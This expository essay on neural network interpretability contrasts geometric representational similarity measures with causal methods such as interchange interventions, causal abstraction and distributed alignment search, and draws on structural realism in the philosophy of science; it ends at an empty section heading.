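# Causal structure and geometry as rival accounts of the real relations among neural network representations

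## Two accounts of which relations among representations are real

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. The list that a layer computes for one input is a *hidden state*. In a language model, which handles text in small pieces called tokens, each layer computes one hidden state per token position. Researchers compare hidden states to find out which inputs a network treats alike, or whether two networks have learned the same thing. They can compare the states by geometry, using the distances and angles between them, or by causal role, using what the network would output if one state replaced another.

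The two comparisons often give different results. Some relations among hidden states, called *privileged relations*, belong to the network itself, while others come from the coordinates or measure chosen to describe it. The dispute is over which relations are privileged.

### States, directions and null spaces

A hidden state of two numbers is a point on a plane, and one of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a way to move, such as raising the first number and leaving the rest alone, though most directions change many numbers at once. A *subspace* is the set of points that can be reached from the origin by moving along some chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane.

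A vector space by itself defines sums and multiples of vectors, but not lengths or angles. Those require an *inner product*, and many different ones are possible. The usual one multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it gives 0, so the two count as orthogonal. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones.

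The *null space* depends on the next layer. Suppose the next layer applies a linear map (weighted sums of the coordinates) that triples the first coordinate and ignores the second. Moving a state along the second coordinate then changes nothing downstream, so that axis is the map's null space. The states (0, 0) and (0, 100) are far apart, but swapping them has no effect, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) are close together and lead to different outputs.

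### Structural realism and the choice of relations

The idea that relations might be what is real comes from structural realism, a position in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall introduced the modern version in 1989 to explain how science can progress while discarding the objects its earlier theories posited. Fresnel described light as a wave in a solid ether, and Maxwell replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, but the form of the theory survived. The epistemic version of structural realism holds that we can know only the relations in the unobservable world. The ontic version is about what exists. Its defenders, as Votsis (2012) puts it in *How not to be a Realist*, all reject some part of the traditional conception of objects, and the most radical do without objects entirely. Both versions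 must specify which relations count, because any collection of things stands in endlessly many. If all of them count, as Newman objected in 1928, we learn little more from a claim about structure than how many things there are. Chakravartty, in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, identifies structures with relations between causal properties, the ones that dispose things to behave in specific ways. The causal account of hidden states applies much the same choice to neural networks.

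### Two ways to compare hidden states

The geometric account takes the inner product as given. A researcher runs a fixed set of inputs through a network and tabulates the inner product, or the distance, between the hidden states for every pair of inputs. This table, called a representational similarity matrix, compares inputs with inputs, so two networks of different sizes, or a network and a brain, yield tables of the same shape. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two such tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first shifts each network's states so that their average is zero, then in effect computes the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector.

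Every such measure ignores some differences between representations. Rotating all the states, or scaling them by a common factor, leaves CKA unchanged. Measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore every invertible linear change. The choice of measure therefore affects results in practice. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out that widely used measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

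*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives a reason to expect geometry to reveal something about function. The geometry of a layer's states constrains what linear maps can decode from them. The next layer can readily access whatever a linear map can decode, so decodable information should be a fair, if imperfect, proxy for what the network uses.

The causal account compares hidden states by their effects on the rest of the network. If the network's output is g(h), where h is the hidden state and g is the computation done by the later layers, then two states are alike to the extent that g gives similar outputs for them. The account also applies to parts of states. If part of h carries the month in "six months after August", then giving that part the value it has for "October" should change the answer from February to April and change nothing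 else. These are counterfactual claims about what the network would do if its hidden state were different, and an experimenter tests them by changing the state and running the later layers.

### The reparametrisation argument

The main argument against raw geometry needs only a little algebra. Take two linear layers in a row, the first with weight matrix W₁ and the second with W₂. The hidden state for an input x is h = W₁x, and the output is W₂W₁x. Now pick any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁, and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

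W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the old output, for every possible input. Each hidden state, though, has moved from h to Qh. The inner product of two states h and k was hᵀk and is now hᵀQᵀQk. Only when QᵀQ is the identity matrix, that is, when Q is a rotation or a reflection, do all the inner products survive. This change of coordinates, compensated in the next layer, is a *reparametrisation*.

A shear in two dimensions shows this. Let Q send (a, b) to (a + b, b). The state (1, 0) stays where it is, and (0, 1) moves to (1, 1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 1/√2, about 0.71, and the distance between them shrinks from 1.41 to 1. If the next layer computed ua + vb from the old state, it can compute the same value from the new one with weights u and v − u, because u(a + b) + (v − u)b = ua + vb. A stronger shear, sending (a, b) to (a + 10b, b), raises the cosine to about 0.995. Two features that looked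 unrelated now look nearly identical, although the network, with its weights adjusted again, behaves exactly as before.

The shear preserves the causal facts. If the difference between two states lay in the null space of the old W₂, the difference between the sheared states lies in the null space of the new W₂, because the null space has moved along with the states. The shear also preserves which states lie on a common line or plane. It does not preserve which directions are orthogonal to the null space, because orthogonality depends on the inner product.

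This freedom exists in deployed models, at least at their last step. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that score each possible output by the inner product of a final hidden state with a vector for that output, a family that includes language models such as GPT-2. If two such models always assign the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, then their final hidden states must be related by an invertible linear map, but their equal behaviour does not determine which one.

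The argument rests on a premise that one can reject. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states it as a criterion: a statistic interpreted as a property of a model's function must take the same value in every version of the model that computes that function. This is reasonable for claims about function. But the original and sheared networks have different weights, so the argument does not yet refute the view that privileged relations belong to the particular trained network, weights included.

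### Where the argument stops

Most layers are not linear. After the weighted sums, a typical layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adjusting later weights cannot always undo a shear applied before this function. For example, ReLU sends the states (1, −1) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the next layer receives different inputs. If the states are sheared first, they become (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and ReLU sends both to (0, 0), so no later weights can recover the difference.

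Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes pass through a layer's activation function. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix does. With ReLU, only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings of each one do, and with sigmoid, only reorderings do. The researchers also transformed one layer in small image classifiers with about 87% accuracy, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy under transformations that ReLU permits than under random rotations.

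In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the freedom to change coordinates without changing the network's output varies by location. The *residual stream*, the running hidden state that every layer reads from and adds to, passes through a normalisation step. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides the state by its root-mean-square size, which rotations preserve but shears do not. So, as Karasan explains, the neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation of the stream, while the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, allows only rotations that keep the mean direction fixed. The freedom under RMSNorm also depends on how one handles its learned multipliers, one for each coordinate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if one leaves varied multipliers in place, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain.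 Shears are allowed again inside an attention head, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists an arbitrary invertible matrix between the query and key weights, and another between the value and output weights.

Cosines in the residual stream therefore pass the test, but cosines between value vectors inside a head do not. Many other statistics fail even in the stream. Karasan examined a standard method for counting how many dimensions a set of states "really" has, which compares the data with a copy whose columns have been shuffled. Across five language models and rotations that left every output unchanged, the count changed at a median rate of 0.79, and a yes-or-no decision based on it changed at a median rate of 0.26. Scores designed to be unaffected by rotation did not change.

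One can also get around the nonlinearity by describing the state in sheared coordinates and undoing the shear just before ReLU acts. This leaves the network's function unchanged but adds a linear map that the existing weights cannot absorb, so whether the result counts as the same network in new coordinates or as a different network is partly a matter of taste.

### Similar states, different functions

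Networks can compute the same function with different geometries. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) determine exactly how much the geometry can vary in networks with two linear layers, by deriving equations for every setting of the weights that solves a given task perfectly. In one example, the task is to place items in a hierarchy, and the hidden states of one perfect solution form the shape of an elephant when plotted together. Their similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it relates to the hierarchy.

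Networks can also have the same hidden states but compute different functions, because the second layer can change while the hidden states stay fixed. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among perfect solutions, RSA correlations between unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Another common test measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's states from another's. Its score depended mainly on which kind of solution the two networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

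The same team then turned to a nonlinear case. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden states for 1,024 of the images until they resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Keeping the labels is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs, so this result alone is weaker evidence than it seems. But transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, could also produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task.

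Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities and still score near zero on CCA, the least strict of the measures above. They constructed pairs of models whose output probabilities grow closer as one parameter rises. The divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the hidden states, which would be 1 for states related by an invertible linear map, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout. The effect was milder in trained image classifiers: two runs with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) had a correlation of 0.55, though their output probabilities also differed a good deal.

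*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. This only appears to contradict the preceding claims, because the paper defines "functional" differently. It considers what an ideal readout could extract from each representation, whereas Braun and colleagues consider what the network's actual readout does with it. Under the first definition, a network that holds some information but ignores it is functionally the same as one that relies on it, and a causal account is meant to capture this difference.

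Functional tests of similarity can also mislead. In *model stitching*, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map, and take good performance as a sign that the two networks represent similar things. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successful stitches into image classifiers from networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even from clustered random noise. A flexible enough map can make different representations appear similar, so causal methods that learn a map may be misled in the same way.

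### Information that is present and unused

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the property is decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that later layers may still never use the property, and that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with it. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested the premise that decodable information is a proxy for function by removing the directions that probes had found and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

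More recent results support the same conclusion. In models built to solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found many task variables that linear probes could decode, but deleting the probes' directions had about as much effect as deleting random ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe that detects truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden state into 16,384 learned features and ranked them by geometric alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random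 features.

The gap is less dramatic than it appears from those numbers. Over five repetitions the figures were 10.5% and 5.9%, and some advantage was to be expected because the team had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

Language models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. When the team copied part of the hidden state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output 14. At the position where the model produces its answer, the circle of months appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum had formed at layer 18.

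The circle was present, but the model did not use it for the calculation. Geometry still plays a part, because the model adds using other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Pushing the hidden state around those circles shifted its answers. Researchers could not have identified which circles mattered by looking at the shapes alone.

Decodable information sometimes does affect a model's behaviour. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes recover the state of the board from its hidden states, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts how editing this internal representation of the board changes which moves the model predicts.

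### The case for a preferred geometry

Defenders of geometric measures have a good reply to the elephant counterexamples, which is that nobody finds them in networks trained in the ordinary way. Training does not set coordinates at random, and it may never produce some of the shears that are algebraically possible.

Braun and colleagues supply the best version of this themselves. They asked which perfect solutions still work when the weights have small random errors. The expected damage grows with the sum of squares of all the hidden states plus the sum of squares of the second layer's weights. If the two hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second layer passes both coordinates through unchanged, each sum is 2, for a total of 4. After the shear, each sum is 3, for a total of 6, so the sheared network is more fragile even though it computes the same function. The solutions that minimise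 this damage all share one similarity matrix, which the training data fix completely, so among them geometry is a reliable guide to the task. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data fixes the similarity matrix in this way.

Ordinary training seems to push in this direction, since it often favours small weights. Nielsen and colleagues report an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that similarity measures should ignore only rotations, because the relative scales of activations matter to the task and rotating the coordinates doesn't change the dynamics of gradient descent. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on a small synthetic task, wider networks also agreed more with one another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 is more ambitious, holding that recent large models converge on a shared representation space as they improve. However, Ciernik,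 Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, raise the worry that this convergence partly reflects the datasets used to measure it.

This result gives good reason to treat geometry as evidence of what a state does, in networks that training has pushed towards small weights. It does not make distance or angle constitutive of what the state does, and Braun and colleagues themselves call the effect an inductive bias rather than a general principle. The unsheared network is also distinguished by how its error would change if its weights changed, so its geometry matters because of a counterfactual, causal fact. Some researchers have accordingly tried to derive an inner product directly from causal effects.

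## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

To test claims about what a hidden state does, researchers write down the algorithm they think a network carries out. They then change one step of the algorithm and the matching part of the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when the outputs agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when any system, including a brain, carries out a computation. One of the paper's examples is a network of thirteen units, small enough to work through by hand.

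### Causal models and interventions

The network's task is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is "same" for two triangles followed by two squares, and "different" for two triangles followed by a square and a circle. Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

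A *causal model* consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and mechanisms that compute each variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm, written as a causal model, is a circuit M with seven variables. A₁ to A₄ hold the four objects, simplified here to 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1, meaning "same", if B₁ equals B₂. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both B₁ and B₂ are 0, so C is 1.

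A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Setting B₁ to 1 disconnects it from A₁ and A₂ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the input above, C then becomes 0, because B₂ is still 0.

An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention in which the experimenter runs a model on a *source* input, records the value of a chosen variable, and then runs the model on a *base* input with the variable fixed at that value. Researchers who work on language models usually call this activation patching. The method applies to networks as well as algorithms because a network is itself a causal model, whose variables are its units and whose mechanisms come from its weights.

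### One exchange, step by step

The hand-built network N takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Its first row of hidden units computes

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero, and their sum is a = |x₁ − x₂|, the gap within the first pair. Likewise, H₃ and H₄ add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. A second row of four units computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output unit combines them:

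y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

A positive y means "different" and zero means "same". If both gaps are 0, y is 0. If one gap is 1 and the other 0, y is 0.01. If both are 1, the sum in the brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a slip. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, so the network would output "different" when it should output "same". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for a larger version of the network with minus signs. For binary inputs, |a − b| would be enough, and the subtracted terms only matter for other numbers. For example, if the numbers in one pair differ by 2 and those in the other differ by 1, neither pair matches, so the output should be "same". It is, because 1 − 2.97 is negative. The network still makes mistakes when one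 difference is more than 199 times the other.

Comparing N with M requires specifying which units correspond to which variable. B₁ corresponds to H₁ and H₂ together and is 1 when those two units have equal values. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way, and C corresponds to y. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second row.

With (1, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source, the intervention copies the first pair's units from source to base.

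| Run | Input | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |
| Source | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| Patched base | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 (copied) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different |

In the algorithm, B₁ is 1 on the source and B₂ is 0 on the base, so the same exchange makes C equal to 0, or "different". This matches the patched network's output. The patch carried over the fact that the first pair matched. It can't have carried over the source's answer, because both unpatched runs end in "same".

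### When an algorithm abstracts a network

One successful exchange doesn't establish much, and the general claim needs a definition. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Let τ be a map that turns a complete list of the network's values into a complete list of the algorithm's, and let ω be a map that turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then H is an *exact transformation* of L if

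τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention and Run gives the values of all its variables. In other words, one can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm, and arrive at the same place. In the exchange above, both routes lead to B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0.

The definition also requires that two interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and that a second intervention on the same variable override the first.

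Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, describe exact transformation as perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature. It doesn't require a variable of the algorithm to correspond to any particular part of the network. *Constructive abstraction*, which they treat as the central notion, adds this requirement. Each high-level variable X has a set Π_X of low-level variables that doesn't overlap with the others, and a map π_X from the values of Π_X to the values of X. Together, these maps determine τ and ω. If this pair is an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

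Lorenz and Tull illustrate this with 99 people voting on a petition that needs more than 49 votes to pass. A coarser model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only each group's total and whether the petition passes. If the first group's total is fixed at 20, the result is the same whichever 20 members vote yes, so the coarse model loses nothing that matters to the result. But fixing a single person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model.

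Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any abstraction of this type: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. We get from N to M by ignoring the second row of units, merging H₁ and H₂ into one variable, and merging the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "the first pair differs".

The match between N and M can fail if one sets H₁ and H₂ both to 5. The two units are equal, so the rule for B₁ gives 1, "the first pair matches". But the network has a = 10. If the second pair matches, so that b = 0, the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network answers "different" where the algorithm predicts "same". No input can produce this state, since at most one of the two units is above zero on any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving π undefined for intermediate values that no input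 produces. Lorenz and Tull use the term *interchange abstraction* for the weaker relation that holds only over values that inputs do produce. Interchange interventions can establish only this weaker relation. M describes N at its *natural states*, the ones N reaches on ordinary inputs, but may be wrong about N in other states.

### What the accuracy score measures

*Parasite Features* (2026) puts the condition for constructive abstraction compactly: for every source and every base, the network's output after the exchange must equal the algorithm's. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of exchanges for which this is true:

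IIA = E[ 1( output of τ(Lᵢ) = output of H_ω(i) ) ].

The inner expression is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and E averages over interventions i drawn from a chosen distribution. The score compares only outputs, whereas exact transformation compares every variable.

With binary values, N has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs of base and source. When the first pair's units come from the source, a comes from the source and b from the base, and the output depends only on a and b. All 256 exchanges therefore match, and the IIA is 100%. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a larger version in which the objects are three shapes, each encoded as a pair of random numbers. Their code confirms the match for all 6,561 pairs of base and source and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

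Trained networks often score below 100%, and these scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose someone patches a part of N that has no effect on the output. The answer stays as it was on the base, which is correct whenever base and source agree about B₁. If all inputs are equally likely, that happens half the time, so the patch scores 50%. If base and source agree about B₁ in 90% of the sampled pairs, it scores 90%. If the source is always the same input as the base, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this dependence on sampling explicit by defining fidelity as an expected value over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. One could also report the worst disagreement instead of the average, as Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019, so that successful exchanges would not offset a failed one.

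A middling score can also come from a correct algorithm matched to the wrong units. Suppose a researcher matches B₁ to H₁ alone and omits H₂. Of the 256 exchanges, 176 still succeed, for an IIA of 69%. Sources that begin with (1, 0) always work, because H₁ encodes that difference. Sources that begin with (0, 1) work only when the base also begins with (0, 1), because H₂ encodes that difference and the researcher didn't copy it. The 69% therefore doesn't measure how often the network follows the algorithm.

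Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such patterns in trained models. They treat inputs as points, connect two of them if exchanges succeed in both directions, and search for groups in which nearly every pair is connected. In one test, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" for three true-or-false conditions and looked for the place where the model stores the final answer. One candidate had an IIA of about 0.78, but it worked mostly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. The answer on those inputs is the same as o₃, and the candidate scored 0.78 because it tracked only o₃, not the full answer. They then made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable, matched it to an earlier place in the network and repeated the procedure there, which recovered the rest of the formula.

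The same group found a more natural failure in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten short statements, such as who filled which cup with what, and then answered a question about one of them. The group tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list, but only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between.

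High scores within a group can also be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues trained a subspace to isolate the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3% on new examples, but around 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that did nothing would also pass that test. The swaps between different languages were the informative ones, and they mostly failed.

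*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each successful exchange as evidence for the hypothesis and IIA as a measure of how faithfully the algorithm describes the model. That seems reasonable if the baseline is known. A failed exchange is more decisive, because it refutes the claim that the algorithm is an exact abstraction under the chosen matching of units to variables, though the algorithm could still be exact under a different matching.

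An algorithm can still be a good explanation when some interventions fail. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as if it matched, and otherwise follows M. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that it strictly implements a slightly different algorithm with the error built in. But the network does exactly what that algorithm prescribes, so adopting it leaves no error to explain. To say that the network *misrepresents* the pair as equal, one has to prefer the simpler and less accurate algorithm. A score just below 100% is compatible with either description.

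### Why causal relations are a candidate for real structure

The philosophical case for causal relations draws on *interventionism*, the account of causation that James Woodward set out in 2003. It starts from the idea that causal relationships are, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, "potentially exploitable for purposes of manipulation and control". On this account, explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, which makes it possible to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. M explains N in this way, because a researcher can use M to work out what the network would output if its first pair had matched, and which units to change to bring that about.

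A similarity matrix supports no such predictions by itself, and a reparametrisation can change it without changing the network's behaviour. For example, multiplying H₁ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can change the matrix, but it leaves the results of all 256 exchanges unchanged. Exchanges also distinguish information that the network uses from information that it merely holds. If one added a unit that computes the variable a but has no outgoing connections, a probe could read the first pair's equality from it perfectly, but exchanging its value would score only 50%, the same as a patch that does nothing.

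This makes a good case that causal relations belong to the network and not to someone's description of it. But interventionism alone doesn't establish realism. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward (2015) presents interventionism as a contribution to methodology rather than a theory of what causation is. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward come closer to what a realist needs in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* by asking which features of the actual world make causal reasoning succeed.

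A neural network's weights are fully known, and nobody disputes that setting a unit to a given value has a definite effect. The dispute is over whether a variable like B₁ is as real as the units, and interventionism has a known weakness here. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward originally defined a cause relative to a chosen set of variables, though he later dropped this relativity for the most general notion of cause. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that interventionism lacks effective constraints on which variables one may choose.

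### Carving the same system into other variables

A second circuit, M*, shows how much depends on that choice. It has the same inputs as M and gives the same answers, but it uses the intermediate variables D₁ and D₂. Like B₁, D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ depends on all four inputs and is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. This is already the final answer, so the output C copies D₂.

On the base input (1, 0, 1, 0), D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, so C is 1. If we set D₁ to 1, as the earlier exchange did with B₁, C stays 1 because it depends only on D₂. Whether the first pair matches is therefore a cause of the answer in M, but the variable that records this fact in M* has no effects.

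But we can convert each circuit into the other without losing information. The inputs and the output stay the same, B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. Every setting of M* then corresponds to exactly one setting of M. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a one-to-one conversion a *translation*. A translation is an *alignment map* when it acts on a network's hidden state and chosen coordinates of the result represent variables of the algorithm.

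Setting B₁ to 1 in M also has a counterpart in M*, but an awkward one, because it partly rewires the circuit. It fixes D₁ at 1 and gives D₂ a new mechanism, under which D₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄. On the base input, D₂ then becomes 0 and so does C, as M predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that such counterparts always exist, so every one-to-one translation is an exact transformation, with interventions that behave like independent switches.

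M* implements M under the translation above. Without translation it doesn't, because B₁ and B₂ both influence the output of M, while D₂ is the only intermediate variable that influences the output of M*. Allowing only linear translations would exclude the one above, since no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ plus a constant gives the required values of B₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's final definition includes this dependence. A system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of allowed translations, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system in that class. They accept even the most permissive class as a minimal notion of implementation, because it still guarantees control over the system in principle. But they share the intuition that M is a poor explanation of M*, and look to generalisation to new inputs to separate good explanations from bad ones. If the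 class has no limits, a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) implies that almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) defines the direction of cause and effect only relative to a set of elementary actions, and describes an urn of coloured balls in which the direction is undefined until someone specifies the actions. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine a researcher who is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that fixing B at 5 won't change A. A colleague does something that fixes B at 5, and A changes too. The researcher replies that this wasn't an intervention on B alone. If she counts an action as an intervention only when the outcome fits her model, no experiment can refute her.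 The paper proves more generally that under this circular reading, every model that fits the passive observations also passes every test by intervention.

Experimenters on neural networks have one advantage in that they know exactly which units they changed and by how much. But what that change represents in the algorithm depends on the translation. If they choose the translation because it makes the algorithm's predictions come true, they are in much the same position as the researcher who is sure about A and B. How serious this problem is depends on how much freedom they had in choosing the translation.

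They can't avoid the choice by allowing no translation at all. Unlike the hand-built network, networks trained on hierarchical equality spread each variable over many units. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that earlier work found no way to sort the units of such a network into groups that behave like B₁ and B₂. The researchers found a match with M only after they rotated the hidden state, using a rotation learned from the exchanges.

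## Distributed alignment search and what it assumes about the space

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is the method that learned this rotation. Before DAS, researchers tested matchings between variables and neurons one at a time and assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dropped that assumption and replaced the one-by-one search with gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error. In DAS, these numbers describe a rotation of the hidden state, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

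### The procedure

DAS works as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the high-level model, a layer of the network, and a number k of coordinates to assign to the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's hidden states, h and s.
3. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect them but preserves all lengths and angles.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh with those of Rs.
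5. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and run the later layers on it.
6. Make the same exchange in the high-level model, and adjust R so that the network's output moves towards the output the model predicts.
7. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA.

DAS trains R by minimising cross-entropy rather than maximising IIA directly, because IIA is a count of right and wrong answers and doesn't respond to tiny changes in R. For a single exchange, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network assigns to the predicted answer. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

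Let r₁ to r_k be the first k rows of R. The patched state is then

h′ = h + (r₁·(s − h))r₁ + … + (r_k·(s − h))r_k.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the patch as the base state plus part of the difference between source and base. This formula uses only k rows of R, so Feucht and colleagues learned only those k directions in their work on months and sums.

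Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Suppose a researcher matches x₁ to the unit h₁, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing x₁ should make the answer "true". But the patched network has h₁ = 0.60 from the source and h₂ = 0.94 from the base, which add up to only 1.54, so it answers "false". If the researcher first rotates both states back by 20 degrees, x₁ and x₂ become separate coordinates. The exchange then produces the state for (1, 1), whose units add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true".

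Exchanging h₁ without rotation gives the predicted answer for all of the 16 possible pairs except this one, because a yes-or-no output can be correct even when the direction is quite inaccurate.

### The equality networks

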